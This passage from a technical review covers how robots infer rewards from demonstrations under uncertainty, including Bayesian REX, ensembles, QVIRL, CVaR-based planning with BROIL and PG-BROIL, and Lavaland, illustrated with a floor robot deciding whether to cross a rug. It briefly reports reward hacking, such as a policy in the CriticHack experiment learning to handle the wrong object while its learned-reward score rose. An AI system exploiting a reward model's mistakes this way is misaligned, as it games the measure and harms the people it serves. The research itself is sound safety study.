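In all three games, the idle policy had the higher predicted average. The 5% mark showed that the idle policy was a bad choice clearly in Beam Rider, less clearly in Breakout, and not at all in Seaquest. About 95% of the sampled rewards gave the idle Seaquest policy a return of at least 842.5, so a robot choosing by the 5% mark would have chosen to do nothing. Adding one ranked recording of the idle policy fixed this by lowering its predicted average to −321.7 and its 5% mark to −578.2.

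The bound can also reject good behaviour. An agent trained on the most probable reward in Breakout scored 401 but had a 5% mark of −370.2. The best demonstration had never reached the upper bricks, so the posterior still included rewards under which the player should leave them alone. Adding one ranked recording from this agent and one from the idle policy raised the agent's 5% mark to 289.1.

Some errors came from differences in recording length. In Space Invaders, one of the authors recorded several styles of play. Hiding behind a barrier scored nothing but had a predicted average of 83.0, while shooting only the aliens in alternate columns scored 315 but had a predicted average of 56.2, because the hiding player survived longer. When the authors compared only the first 600 steps of each recording, the three best styles ranked highest. They caution that the bounds hold only if the learned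 features are good, the sampler has explored the posterior properly and the rankings are accurate.

### Ensembles and reward variances

An ensemble is a simpler way to estimate uncertainty because it needs neither a prior nor a sampler. An engineer trains several reward networks, each with different random starting weights and a different selection of the data, and uses their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty.

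Brown and colleagues compared Bayesian REX with an ensemble of five networks trained on the same ranked demonstrations. The ensemble gave the idle policy the lowest predicted average in all five games, including Seaquest, where Bayesian REX had failed. But it was worse at comparing policies that played the game. In Beam Rider, it gave the strongest of the four partly trained policies a 5% mark of −304.0, below the −119.5 it gave the weakest. In Seaquest, it predicted the highest average return for the weakest of the four, and an agent trained on its reward scored zero.

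The same paper tested dropout, which randomly switches off some of one network's weights to get a range of predictions. In three of the five games, dropout failed to flag the idle policy as risky. Its predictions do not necessarily converge as more data arrive, so their spread can be a poor measure of what the robot could still learn.

Ensemble members can also agree when the demonstrations leave the reward uncertain. If five networks learn from the floor robot's one detour, and training favours the smallest penalty that explains it well, all five could learn a penalty near 5. Their agreement would suggest that the penalty was known, although the posterior still gives a penalty of 20 a probability of 0.43.

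A network can also predict a variance along with each reward. Lin and Shin (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, trained such a network on ranked demonstrations. The variance was higher where good and bad demonstrators visited the same situations, which made the rankings harder to interpret. Policies trained on the predicted average reward did better than those from an earlier ranking method that learns a single reward. However, policy training did not use the variance, so the robot was not trained to avoid uncertain situations.

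Some reward variance comes from randomness in the reward itself rather than uncertainty about what the reward is. Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the reward as random because the same grip on a fragile object can turn out well on one attempt and badly on the next. Likewise, if the floor robot's owner minded it crossing the rug on wet days but not on dry ones, the penalty would vary from crossing to crossing. More demonstrations would not remove that variation.

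### Modelling action values directly

Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combine ValueWalk's reversed calculation with a faster alternative to sampling. Their method, QVIRL, uses variational inference: it picks a simple family of probability distributions and adjusts the settings until the result is close to the posterior. It has four main parts:

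1. A neural network takes a state and an action and predicts the mean and standard deviation of the action's value. It also produces a set of numbers that determines how strongly the values of different actions are correlated.
2. QVIRL works out the distribution of the reward from the distribution of the values. This requires the value of the best next action, which is hard to calculate exactly when all the values are uncertain, so the method approximates it by comparing actions two at a time.
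3. It calculates how probable the demonstrated actions are under the Boltzmann rule, averaged over the uncertain values.
4. Training adjusts the network to make the demonstrations probable while keeping the reward distribution close to the prior.

The correlations matter because the demonstrations reveal only differences between action values. Adding 10 to the value of every action in a state leaves the person's choices unchanged. A model that treated the values as independent would miss that they can all be too high or too low together.

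Bajgar and colleagues tested QVIRL on 100 random gridworlds with 64 squares each, using five demonstrations of five steps. They used ValueWalk's samples as the reference. For each method, they calculated an interval for every square that should contain the true reward 90% of the time. QVIRL's intervals contained it 90.1% of the time, ValueWalk's 88.8% and AVRIL's only 52.1%. AVRIL was far too confident because it ties the reward to a single estimate of the action values.

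The conditions favoured QVIRL, though. The simulated demonstrators followed the Boltzmann rule with the same β that QVIRL assumed, and the researchers drew the rewards from the same distribution that it used as its prior. With real people, neither the rule nor the prior would be exactly right.

QVIRL also learned two Atari games from raw screen images, using 20 demonstrations of each. It averaged 19.7 points in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders, close to the 20.0 and 740 of IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method that learns a single value function. It gave much higher probabilities than IQ-Learn to the expert's actions in recordings it had not seen. Bayesian REX had already learned from Atari screens, but it kept its features fixed during inference, while QVIRL trains the whole network together. Exact sampling is not practical at this scale, so it is not known whether QVIRL's reward intervals are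 as accurate on Atari as on the gridworlds.

Using the posterior to choose cautious policies worked less well. On the random gridworlds, the researchers compared policies that maximised the average return with policies that maximised the average over the worst 10% of cases, a measure called conditional value at risk (CVaR). They used ValueWalk's posterior to judge the worst cases, and scaled returns so that a random policy scored 0 and the best policy under the true reward scored 100.

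| Method | What the policy maximises | Return under the true reward | Average return in the worst 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | Average return | 75.4 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk | Worst 10% | 75.8 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL | Average return | 70.8 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL | Worst 10% | 66.9 | 49.7 |

QVIRL's cautious policy gained only 0.7 points in the worst cases, well within the margin of error, and lost 3.9 points under the true reward. The authors suggest that QVIRL captures the middle of the posterior better than its tails. So accurate 90% intervals are not enough for a robot that plans around the worst cases.

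A smaller example, set in a gridworld, shows what caution is meant to do. The robot knew the reward of every tile except one, which had a prior mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. It saw one demonstration, which was consistent with both crossing that tile and going around it. From the bottom right corner, the robot could reach the goal quickly by crossing the unknown tile or take a longer route around it. Under the average reward, crossing had a value of 8.0 and going around 5.2, so the robot crossed. When the researchers made it subtract two standard deviations from the average, the value of crossing fell to 2.7, and the robot went around without having seen another demonstration.

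QVIRL's posterior can also help a robot choose which demonstration to ask for. On the gridworlds, the robot could request up to 30 short demonstrations from starting squares of its choice. QVIRL improved almost as fast as ValueWalk, while AVRIL stopped improving after about 10 requests. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing task, the robot began with one demonstration and chose where each further ten-step demonstration should start. The researchers tested two rules for choosing, one meant to gain the most information about the reward and one meant to reduce the risk of high regret. Both did much better than choosing at random, so using the robot's uncertainty to choose demonstrations made each one more useful.

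QVIRL also needs little computing time. Apart from the Atari games, each training run took 2 to 15 minutes on one processor core. Pong took about 90 minutes on a graphics processor and Space Invaders about seven hours. These times are acceptable for training a robot before use, but a robot learning from camera images could not retrain this way while its owner waited for the next question.

### Reward models for general-purpose robots

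Researchers increasingly pair large general-purpose robot policies with learned reward or value models, which estimate how well the robot is doing. Few of these models output uncertainty estimates, and those estimates usually concern the robot's progress rather than what the person wants.

Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, surveyed 114 such methods. Some judge whether the task succeeded or how far along it is. Others compare two attempts or predict the return or the time still needed. Most of the prominent examples produce a single number or label:

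- The models in *RoboReward* (2026) watch a video of a finished attempt and grade it from 1 to 5.
- *Large Reward Models* (2026) trains vision-language models, which process both images and text, to write out a judgement. A simple program then converts the text into a number or a yes-or-no answer.
- Robometer, as *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) describes it, learns to predict progress, success and which of two attempts is better.

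A single grade doesn't show when it is likely to be wrong, so a robot that receives only the grade can't give it less weight in those cases. The larger RoboReward model was the most accurate of 22 models overall, but on recordings of one two-armed robot its grades were off by an average of 1.39 points on the five-point scale.

Some models calculate probabilities but use them for something other than measuring uncertainty. *TOPReward* (2026) converts a vision-language model's internal probabilities into a progress score. A middling score could mean either that the task is half done or that the model is uncertain.

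Liang and colleagues do list exceptions. WARP-RM predicts a distribution over progress. ProgressLM can label a question unanswerable. SAFE monitors a policy's internal signals and raises an alarm when its failure score crosses a threshold that its developers set using successful runs. But when Liang and colleagues tested 27 models on 1,117 videos of real robots, none of the models flagged when the camera view needed to judge the task was missing. The best models still ranked complete attempts well enough to help select good recordings.

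Training a policy to maximise one of these scores is riskier than using the score to sort recordings, because the policy can learn to exploit the model's mistakes. In CriticHack, an experiment the survey cites, training against a fixed learned reward could increase both the robot's successes and the number of times it handled the wrong object.

Even a perfectly calibrated progress model would not solve the floor robot's problem. If the instruction is to cross the room, both routes succeed, and the model could correctly give each a 100% chance of success. To choose between the rug and the tiles, the robot would still need probabilities for the owner's possible penalties.

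## Choosing behaviour that holds up across the possible rewards

The robot needs a rule for turning its reward posterior into a policy. These rules differ mainly in how much weight they give to unlikely rewards under which a mistake would be serious.

Suppose the floor robot has seen two detours in the original room and now has to cross a new room. The rug is the same, but the tiled detour has a penalty of 16 instead of 4.

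| Rug penalty | Probability after two detours | Cost of crossing | Cost of detour | Regret of crossing | Regret of detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.007 | 2 | 16 | 0 | 14 |
| 1 | 0.036 | 3 | 16 | 0 | 13 |
| 5 | 0.455 | 7 | 16 | 0 | 9 |
| 20 | 0.502 | 22 | 16 | 6 | 0 |

### Six rules applied to the rug

In the next table, ρ(π, R) is the expected return of policy π under reward function R. VaR and CVaR use a tail level α of 0.9, and the blend gives equal weight to the average and CVaR.

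| Rule | What the robot maximises | Crossing | Detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single guess | ρ(π, R) for the most probable R | −22 | −16 | detour |
| Average reward | E[ρ(π, R)] | −14.34 | −16 | cross |
| Worst case | lowest ρ(π, R) over all possible R | −22 | −16 | detour |
| VaR | return at the worst 10% mark | −22 | −16 | detour |
| CVaR | average return in the worst 10% | −22 | −16 | detour |
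| Blend | ½ average + ½ CVaR | −18.17 | −16 | detour |

Only the average-reward robot crosses. It saves 1.66 on average but has about an even chance of paying 22.

The best-guess robot takes the detour only because 20 is slightly more probable than 5. If the engineer's prior had favoured 5 by a little over 10%, this robot would have planned as if crossing cost 7 for certain. Robots using the other four rules take the detour because those rules focus on the bad outcomes, but the four rules lead to different choices when the bad outcome is less likely.

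### Planning for the worst case

A worst-case method looks for the policy whose lowest return is as high as possible:

maximise over π the minimum over R of ρ(π, R)

Brown and colleagues note that most earlier work on safe IRL took this approach. Cautious planning can protect a robot from things its designer never considered. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer who writes a reward function for a robot and tests it on grass and dirt. The robot later meets lava. A reward that punished lava would have led to the same behaviour in the tests, so the robot treats the written reward only as evidence about what the engineer wanted on grass and dirt. The weight on lava remains uncertain, so a risk-averse robot drives around the lava.

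The drawback is that one very unlikely reward can determine the robot's behaviour. Brown and colleagues describe a robot that avoids any unfamiliar patch of red floor because it could be lava. If the engineer adds a rug penalty of 200 with a probability of one in a million, the worst-case cost of crossing rises from 22 to 202, and the robot will accept any detour that costs less than 202. But the average cost in the worst 10% of cases rises by less than 0.01.

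Some worst-case methods don't use the probabilities. In Linear Programming Apprenticeship Learning (LPAL), which Syed, Bowling and Schapire published in 2008, an imaginary adversary picks the reward weights that make the robot look worst compared with the demonstrator. Brown and colleagues adapted it to allow positive and negative weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. The adversary's best choice is then to put all the weight on the feature where the robot's total differs most from the demonstrator's. The robot therefore has to match the demonstrator's total for every feature, including features that the demonstrations suggest are harmless, so it ends up imitating the demonstrator and gets little benefit from having inferred a reward.

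### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

VaR excludes a chosen fraction of the worst outcomes. If X is a policy's return under a reward drawn from the posterior, then

VaR_α[X] = the largest x for which P(X ≥ x) ≥ α

With α = 0.9, value at risk (VaR) is the highest return that the policy has at least a 90% chance of reaching. But VaR doesn't depend on how bad the outcomes below that return are. Suppose more evidence had left only two possible penalties, 5 with probability 0.93 and 20 with probability 0.07. The VaR of crossing would be −7, and it would still be −7 if the larger penalty were 2,000.

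VaR is also hard to optimise. With 2,000 equally probable reward samples and α = 0.95, the robot may ignore the 100 samples under which its policy does worst. The best policy depends on which 100 it ignores, and there are far too many possible selections to check them all. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes the problem as NP-hard for general reward distributions, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Dynamic programming, the usual shortcut for planning, calculates the value of a task from the values of its later stages. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025), which studies returns that vary by chance, explains that this fails for VaR because VaRs don't add up across stages.

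The problem is much easier if the uncertainty about rewards follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). VaR is then the average return minus a fixed multiple of its standard deviation, and standard solvers can optimise it. *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity* (2023) points out that this approach needs the exact distribution as an input. The rug posterior has two peaks, at 5 and 20, so a Gaussian fits it badly. The Gaussian formula gives a VaR of −24.2 for crossing, which is worse than the return under any of the four possible penalties.

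CVaR avoids both problems. It averages the outcomes in the tail instead of ignoring them, and it leads to a convex optimisation problem, which solvers can handle efficiently. The simplest definition is the average of all outcomes at or below the VaR, but this fails when a few outcomes carry most of the probability. In the two-penalty example, every outcome is at or below −7, so the definition would give the overall average, −8.05. The general formula is

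CVaR_α[X] = maximum over σ of (σ − E[(σ − X)₊] / (1 − α))

where (σ − X)₊ is the amount by which the return falls short of σ, or 0 if it doesn't. In the example the best σ is −7, which gives −7 − (0.07 × 15) / 0.1 = −17.5. A robot that maximised CVaR would therefore take the detour at a cost of 16, while one that maximised VaR would cross.

### BROIL

Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning (BROIL), the method that Brown and colleagues proposed in 2020, blends the average with CVaR:

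maximise over π: λ × E[ψ(π, R)] + (1 − λ) × CVaR_α[ψ(π, R)]

Here ψ measures how well the policy does under reward R, and for now it is the return, ρ(π, R). The risk weight λ ranges from 1, where risk has no effect, to 0, where only the tail counts.

BROIL turns this into a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. To do this, it chooses how often the robot takes each action in each state rather than choosing the policy directly.

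1. Let u(s, a) be the expected number of times the robot takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The return under reward R is the sum of u(s, a) × R(s, a), which is linear in u.
2. The visits have to be physically possible. For each state s, the total visits must equal the probability of starting there plus the discounted arrivals from other states: Σₐ u(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) u(s′, a′), where the second sum runs over all previous states s′ and actions a′. No visit count can be negative.
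3. Draw reward samples R₁, R₂, … with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, and let ψᵢ be the performance under Rᵢ. Give each sample a shortfall zᵢ that is at least 0 and at least σ − ψᵢ.
4. Choose u, σ and the shortfalls to maximise λ Σ pᵢψᵢ + (1 − λ)(σ − Σ pᵢzᵢ / (1 − α)). (The standard-form version in the paper's appendix adds the shortfall term where it should subtract it.)
5. Recover the policy by dividing u(s, a) by the total visits to s. The result is the probability of taking action a in state s.

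This works because the visits depend on the policy and the environment but not on the reward, so the program can score the same visits under every reward sample. On a laptop, Brown and colleagues solved a gridworld with 3,600 squares in about two minutes on average, not counting the time to get the reward samples. They cite two hours for a method that optimises CVaR on a gridworld of similar size, where the reward is known and the risk comes from chance.

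In the rug example, the only choice is the probability q of crossing. Averaged over the posterior, crossing is better than the detour by 1.66. In the worst 10% of cases it is worse by 6. The objective is therefore

λ(−16 + 1.66q) + (1 − λ)(−16 − 6q) = −16 + q(7.66λ − 6)

The robot crosses only if λ is above 6 / 7.66, or about 0.78. At any lower λ, it takes the detour, which reduces its worst possible cost from 22 to 16 without any new data but raises its average cost from 14.34 to 16.

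### PG-BROIL

The linear program needs a list of all the states and a model of how actions lead from one to another. The states of a robot arm whose joints can take any angle can't all be listed, and its engineers may not have an accurate model. PG-BROIL, by Javed and colleagues, optimises the same objective with a policy gradient, which runs a policy and then adjusts its parameters, θ, to make the more successful actions more likely.

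The derivation starts with the gradient, which is the direction in which changing θ improves the objective fastest. Let vᵢ be the policy's expected return under reward sample Rᵢ. The gradient of the average return is Σ pᵢ∇vᵢ. For CVaR, first find the best σ for the current policy, called σ*, and hold it fixed. Samples with returns above σ* have no shortfall and contribute nothing. Each of the others contributes pᵢ∇vᵢ / (1 − α). The two parts combine to give

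Σ pᵢ∇vᵢ × (λ + (1 − λ) / (1 − α) × 1[vᵢ ≤ σ*])

where 1[vᵢ ≤ σ*] is 1 for samples in the tail and 0 for the rest.

The standard policy-gradient formula makes ∇vᵢ the average, over many runs, of Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) × Aᵢₜ. The advantage Aᵢₜ measures how much better the action at step t was than the policy's usual behaviour, according to Rᵢ. The term ∇log π is the same for every reward sample, so the method can combine all the samples into one weight per action:

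wₜ = Σ pᵢAᵢₜ × (λ + (1 − λ) / (1 − α) × 1[vᵢ ≤ σ*])

An ordinary policy-gradient algorithm can then use wₜ in place of its usual advantage. Each update has five steps:

1. Run the current policy and record what happens. Each recorded run is a rollout.
2. Score the same rollouts under every reward sample and estimate each vᵢ.
3. Find σ* by trying each vᵢ in turn. The CVaR formula changes slope only at those values, so one of them is always a maximum.
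4. Calculate wₜ for every recorded action.
5. Make actions with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely.

With α = 0.9 and λ = 0.5, relative to its probability, a reward in the tail gets 11 times as much weight as one outside it (5.5 against 0.5). The policy therefore improves mainly on the rewards under which it currently does badly.

PG-BROIL needs the same number of rollouts per update as ordinary training on a single reward. It takes more computing time only because it scores each step under every reward sample. In their experiments with demonstrations, Javed and colleagues used 20 reward samples, and their usual setting was 4,000 steps of practice per round of training, which makes 80,000 reward calculations per round. PG-BROIL still needs practice, in simulation or on a real robot.

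The formula can be too cautious when there are only a few possible rewards. If the return under one reward is exactly σ*, the formula counts all of that reward's probability, even the part outside the tail. In the rug example, a penalty of 20 has a probability of 0.50, but the tail covers only 0.10. The CVaR part of the gradient therefore gives that penalty five times the correct weight, and the robot would keep taking the detour until λ reached about 0.95. The error is small with many samples whose returns all differ.

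Javed and colleagues also found that training could become unstable when λ was close to 0, probably because rewards abruptly enter and leave the tail. They tried a smoother measure, entropic risk, and got similar results. Entropic risk is −(1/a) log E[exp(−aX)], where a larger a gives more weight to bad outcomes.

### Absolute return or performance relative to the demonstrator

Both methods can also measure performance relative to the demonstrator:

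ψ(π, R) = ρ(π, R) − ρ(π_E, R)

where π_E is the demonstrator's policy. Brown and colleagues call this baseline regret. With a weighted-sum reward, it equals Σ wⱼ(μ_π,ⱼ − μ_E,ⱼ), where the two μ terms are the robot's and the demonstrator's totals for feature j. If the totals for a feature are equal, uncertainty about its weight adds no risk. The risk comes from doing more or less of something than the demonstrator did.

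This comparison also removes a kind of uncertainty that demonstrations can't resolve. Suppose an owner with a rug penalty of 20 also gains 30 whenever the robot gets across a room, whichever route it takes. This bonus doesn't affect the choice of route, so the demonstrations contain no evidence of it. But it raises that owner's return from crossing the rug from −22 to 8. The worst likely return is then −7 for crossing the rug, under a penalty of 5, and −16 for taking the detour. A robot that maximised the CVaR of its absolute return would therefore cross the rug.

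The demonstrator earns the same 30, so subtracting the demonstrator's return cancels it. The robot's worst result relative to the demonstrator is then −18 if it crosses and −12 if it takes the detour, so it takes the detour again. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved a related result, that adding a constant to the features in the training environment leaves the posterior unchanged. A cautious robot therefore needs a fixed point of comparison to keep such constants from affecting its choices.

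In the original example, without the bonus, both measures give the same choice. The demonstrator never touched the rug and has a return of −4 under all four penalties, so subtracting it doesn't affect the choice. The measures also agree when λ = 1, because the demonstrator's average return is the same whichever policy is chosen.

Comparing the robot's behaviour with the demonstrator's makes unfamiliar behaviour look riskier. But Javed and colleagues point out that the robot can still outperform the demonstrator on features whose reward weights it knows well, while copying the demonstrator on the rest.

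Measuring regret against the best possible policy reverses the choice in the new room. Crossing has a regret of at most 6, while the detour's regret averages 10.8 in its worst 10% of cases. Crossing also has the lower average regret overall (3.0 against 4.7), so a robot that had to commit to one route would cross at every λ. If the robot could choose at random, it would cross about 70% of the time when λ is below 0.78, which lowers its average regret in the worst 10% of cases to about 4. At higher λ, it would always cross. This measure counts a needless detour as a loss, like damage to the rug. If the owner mainly fears a ruined rug, absolute return or comparison with the demonstrator is the better measure.

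### Who sets lambda and alpha

Brown and colleagues let the user choose the level of caution and say it should suit the application. They give 0.9 to 1 as the typical range of α for risk-sensitive uses. According to *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019), people commonly choose a 5% tail to get a meaningful guarantee without being too cautious. The method becomes worst-case planning at α = 1, as *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) notes for VaR.

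A high α also needs enough reward samples. The BROIL experiment with a demonstration used an α of 0.95 and 2,000 samples, so the tail contained 100. Javed and colleagues used the same α with 20 samples for a simulated litter-collecting robot. If those samples are equally probable, the tail contains only one, and CVaR depends only on the worst sample.

The published experiments give little guidance on choosing λ. Javed and colleagues reported results for the best λ they tried in the litter task (0.8) and in the Atari game Boxing (0.3), and used 0.15 for a simulated robot arm. They could compare settings because they knew the true reward, which isn't available for a robot in someone's home. The range of values also suggests that a λ that works for one task may not suit another.

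An engineer can instead ask the owner about concrete trade-offs. In the new room, the detour lowers the average return by 1.66 but raises the average return in the worst cases, the CVaR, by 6. An owner who would accept that trade has a λ below 0.78. More generally, one unit of average return is worth λ / (1 − λ) units of CVaR. The owner should make this choice because the owner bears the loss if the rug is ruined. The engineer still has to explain the choice and provide a sensible default.

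The engineer can also calculate the average and CVaR for several values of λ and show the owner the resulting options. This needs only the posterior, but any errors in the posterior will affect the results. With the same two detours, assuming a rationality parameter β of 0.1 instead of 1 would lower the rug threshold from 0.78 to about 0.67, while assuming β = 10 would raise it to 0.80. An owner with a λ of 0.5 gets the same answer in all three cases.

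The trade-off looks less attractive in Bajgar and colleagues' random gridworlds, where maximising CVaR with the most accurate posterior raised the return in the worst 10% of cases by 2.2 points but lowered the posterior average by 4.4. If those differences are accurate, it is worthwhile only for λ below a third, but both differences are small compared with the margins of error.

The same experiment shows a drawback of caution when data are scarce. A cautious robot would have rejected the best policy under the true reward because that policy averaged −4.1 in the worst 10% of cases, compared with 62.1 for the cautious policy. The demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 squares, and the best policy did not avoid the rest.

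### Reward-robust methods from 2026

Some recent methods start with an imperfect hand-written or learned reward, often called the proxy, rather than a posterior from demonstrations. They protect the robot against errors in the proxy.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) gives less weight to rewards where several value networks disagree or human ratings vary. In tests with simulated raters, this reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6%. The method assumes that larger errors in the reward come with more disagreement, which fails when the networks agree on the wrong reward, as an ensemble could in the rug example. Discounting can also backfire when the uncertain reward is a penalty. Multiplying the rug penalty by a number below 1 would shrink it and make the robot more likely to cross, whereas subtracting an amount for uncertainty from the reward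 would make the penalty larger.

A worst-case method from Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, considers every reward that has a correlation of r with the proxy in situations that a reference policy visits. With the proxy scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 there, the robot maximises

r × E[proxy] − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − E[proxy]²)

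where E[proxy] is the robot's average proxy reward and χ² measures how far its visits differ from those of the reference policy. At r = 1 the robot trusts the proxy completely, and a lower r keeps it closer to familiar behaviour. Someone has to choose r, just as someone has to choose λ.

Nothing limits how bad the true reward could be in places the reference policy never goes. If the reference is a demonstrator who always stays on the tiles, the floor robot would never cross the rug, however long the detour. A second version of the method reduces this problem by requiring the reward to be a weighted sum of known features. The engineer can also read those weights to see which errors would reduce the robot's performance most.

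Other work removes redundant rewards, which have different values but lead to the same behaviour. In *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026) consider rewards that differ by a shaping term, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ assigns a number to each state, s is the current state and s′ is the next. Adding this term shifts every policy's return by the same constant, so it never changes which policy is better. Liu, Summa and colleagues set that constant to zero, which avoids the problem that the bonus of 30 caused in the rug example, and then keep one reward from each group of equivalent rewards.

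In the smallest example, a robot chooses between two actions that lead to the same place, and each action's reward can be anything from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so the square of possible reward pairs can be reduced to a line from −1 to 1. Every policy's worst-case return stays the same, but the search for the worst reward no longer includes changes that don't affect behaviour.

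The method did better than the standard robust version on all eight benchmarks, with average returns 18% or 39% higher depending on the type of robustness. Both did much worse on a simulated walking task when the researchers changed the reward substantially during training. The method's return under the original reward was −188, compared with about 3,390 without the change. The standard version's was −260, compared with about 2,860.

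## What experiments with fixed demonstrations found

Researchers can test what caution adds by giving two robots the same demonstrations and changing only how each one handles the remaining uncertainty about the reward. In most such experiments, the cautious robot spent less time in places whose reward was unknown, and sometimes it also did the task better. But the tasks were mostly small simulations with a few hand-made features. In a comparison across 100 random gridworlds, caution made little difference when the robot's posterior over rewards was accurate.

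### Unfamiliar terrain

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned their 2017 lava example into a gridworld called Lavaland. An engineer writes a reward for a map that is 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the robot has to reach a target on maps where 5% of the squares are lava. One robot takes the written reward literally. The other works out which rewards would have led to similar behaviour on the original map and plans for the worst of them. The robot learns from a written reward, but one version of the method treats that reward much like demonstrations. It calculates how a robot would behave under the reward, then runs IRL as if that behaviour had been observed β times.

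The cautious robot entered lava less often than the literal one. In a second test, the robot had two terrain sensors that agreed everywhere on the original map. On the new maps, one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. A robot that relied on the wrong sensor would drive into the lava to collect the reward, while the cautious robot went to the target that both sensors recognized.

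Both tests used simple, ready-made terrain features. A harder version gave the robot only 50 noisy numbers for each square. It still avoided lava when the engineer fitted the reward directly to those numbers. Every method did much worse when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. The cautious robot did worse because the written reward was no longer a simple weighted sum of the numbers, which made it harder to find weights that matched the behaviour under that reward and to estimate their uncertainty.

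The cautious robot's results also depended on the reference point, and were best when the researchers compared each path with average behaviour on the original map. This supports measuring performance relative to a demonstrator. The researchers warn that their robot would avoid good surprises, such as a pot of gold, as well as bad ones.

Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021) ran a similar test with demonstrations in *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*. A person steered a simulated ground robot around a mud-free part of a village, staying almost entirely on asphalt. The robot then had to drive three routes in areas with mud. The researchers trained three reward models on the same demonstrations. One used maximum-entropy IRL, a standard method that learns a single set of weights. The other two used a posterior over 64 possible sets of weights,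 one with a nearly uniform prior and the other with a prior that favored some terrains over others. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Reward model | Time in mud, route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 | Path length, route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 31% | 17% | 90% | 327 | 267 | 465 |
| Posterior, uniform prior | 21% | 0% | 0% | 336 | 436 | 455 |
| Posterior, informed prior | 6% | 0% | 0% | 343 | 431 | 493 |

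Maximum-entropy IRL left the weight on mud at its starting value of 0 because the demonstrations contained no mud. It gave grass a weight of −0.304, so its robot preferred mud to grass. The other two models kept the robot out of the mud on two routes. On route 2 this made the path more than 60% longer, but on the other routes, path lengths differed by at most 6%.

The method's caution rule did not affect these results, though. The rule gives a terrain the lowest possible weight if its uncertainty is at least 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. The uncertainty for mud was 0.981 with the uniform prior and 0.797 with the informed one, so both models used the average weight instead. With the uniform prior, that average was −0.687. It was negative at least partly because the researchers had allowed weights of −2, −1, 0 and 1, which average −0.5 before any demonstrations. If they had allowed −1, 0, 1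 and 2, the same demonstrations might have given mud a positive weight.

Lowering the threshold to 0.95 would have triggered the rule for both grass and mud in the model with the uniform prior. Both would have received a weight of −2, so the robot would no longer have preferred one to the other.

The simulator also supplied perfect terrain labels, and Ellis and colleagues note that their method needs a label even for terrain whose reward is unknown. Some newer work uses features from camera images instead. *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields* (2025) infers risk from the places that people avoid in videos, including small detours, and combines this risk with a language model's estimates of which objects are risky near each other. *TravSUITE* (2026) combines uncertainty-aware IRL with terrain estimation to judge where a robot can travel. For the floor robot, a prior from a language model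 might make a high rug penalty more likely before anyone demonstrates a detour.

### BROIL on two small problems

The first BROIL experiment used a prior over rewards and no demonstrations. A factory's machines pass through four stages of ageing, and at each stage the factory can replace parts or do nothing. Doing nothing costs little on average but has a small chance of costing a lot, and the possible losses grow as the machine ages. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 possible reward functions and set α to 0.99, so the tail contained 20 of them.

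With λ = 1, the policy never replaced any parts. With λ = 0, it always replaced them in the last stage and sometimes did so in the second and third. Policies with λ between these values gave up a little average return for a large improvement in CVaR. Some improvement was guaranteed because the researchers scored the policies on the same 2,000 rewards that BROIL had used to choose them. The experiment therefore shows how large the trade-off can be, but it doesn't test how well the policies would do if the prior were wrong about the true reward.

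The second experiment resembles the rug problem. A gridworld has white and red squares with unknown costs and an exit in the bottom right corner. In the only demonstration, the demonstrator walks to the exit over white squares. This suggests that red is worse than white, but not by how much. From the top right, where the demonstrator never went, the shortest way out crosses red. The methods behaved as follows:

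| Method | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Maximum-entropy IRL | Moves partly at random, sometimes through red and sometimes away from the exit |
| LPAL (worst case) | Avoids red but wanders, because it tries to match the demonstrator's feature totals |
| BROIL, average return | Takes a shortcut through red |
| BROIL, CVaR of the return | Takes a shortcut through the red square on the far right |
| BROIL, CVaR relative to the demonstrator | Avoids red completely |

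The two fully cautious versions of BROIL used the same posterior but treated the red squares differently. The version that optimised absolute return took a shortcut across them, because white squares might also carry a large penalty, which makes a long walk over them risky. The version that measured its return relative to the demonstrator's avoided red because the demonstrator had never stepped on it. Setting λ to 0 is therefore not enough to make a robot avoid unfamiliar things. Brown and colleagues warn that BROIL's policies may not match people's intuitions about safe behaviour.

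BROIL had better average and worst-case results than maximum-entropy IRL and LPAL, but the researchers again scored policies on the posterior samples rather than on a chosen true reward. LPAL was also at a disadvantage because it assumes accurate knowledge of the demonstrator's feature totals, which takes a very large number of demonstrations, and it received only one. Comparing BROIL's policies at different values of λ is fairer because they all use the same posterior.

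### PG-BROIL with known probabilities

Javed and colleagues first tested PG-BROIL on three simulated tasks in which they specified the probabilities of the possible rewards themselves. In the navigation task, a robot has to reach a goal and can save distance by crossing grey areas, which might represent grass that hides mud or holes. Each step in a grey area has one of five possible effects:

| Effect on the reward | Probability |
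|---|---|
| +50 | 0.40 |
| +40 | 0.30 |
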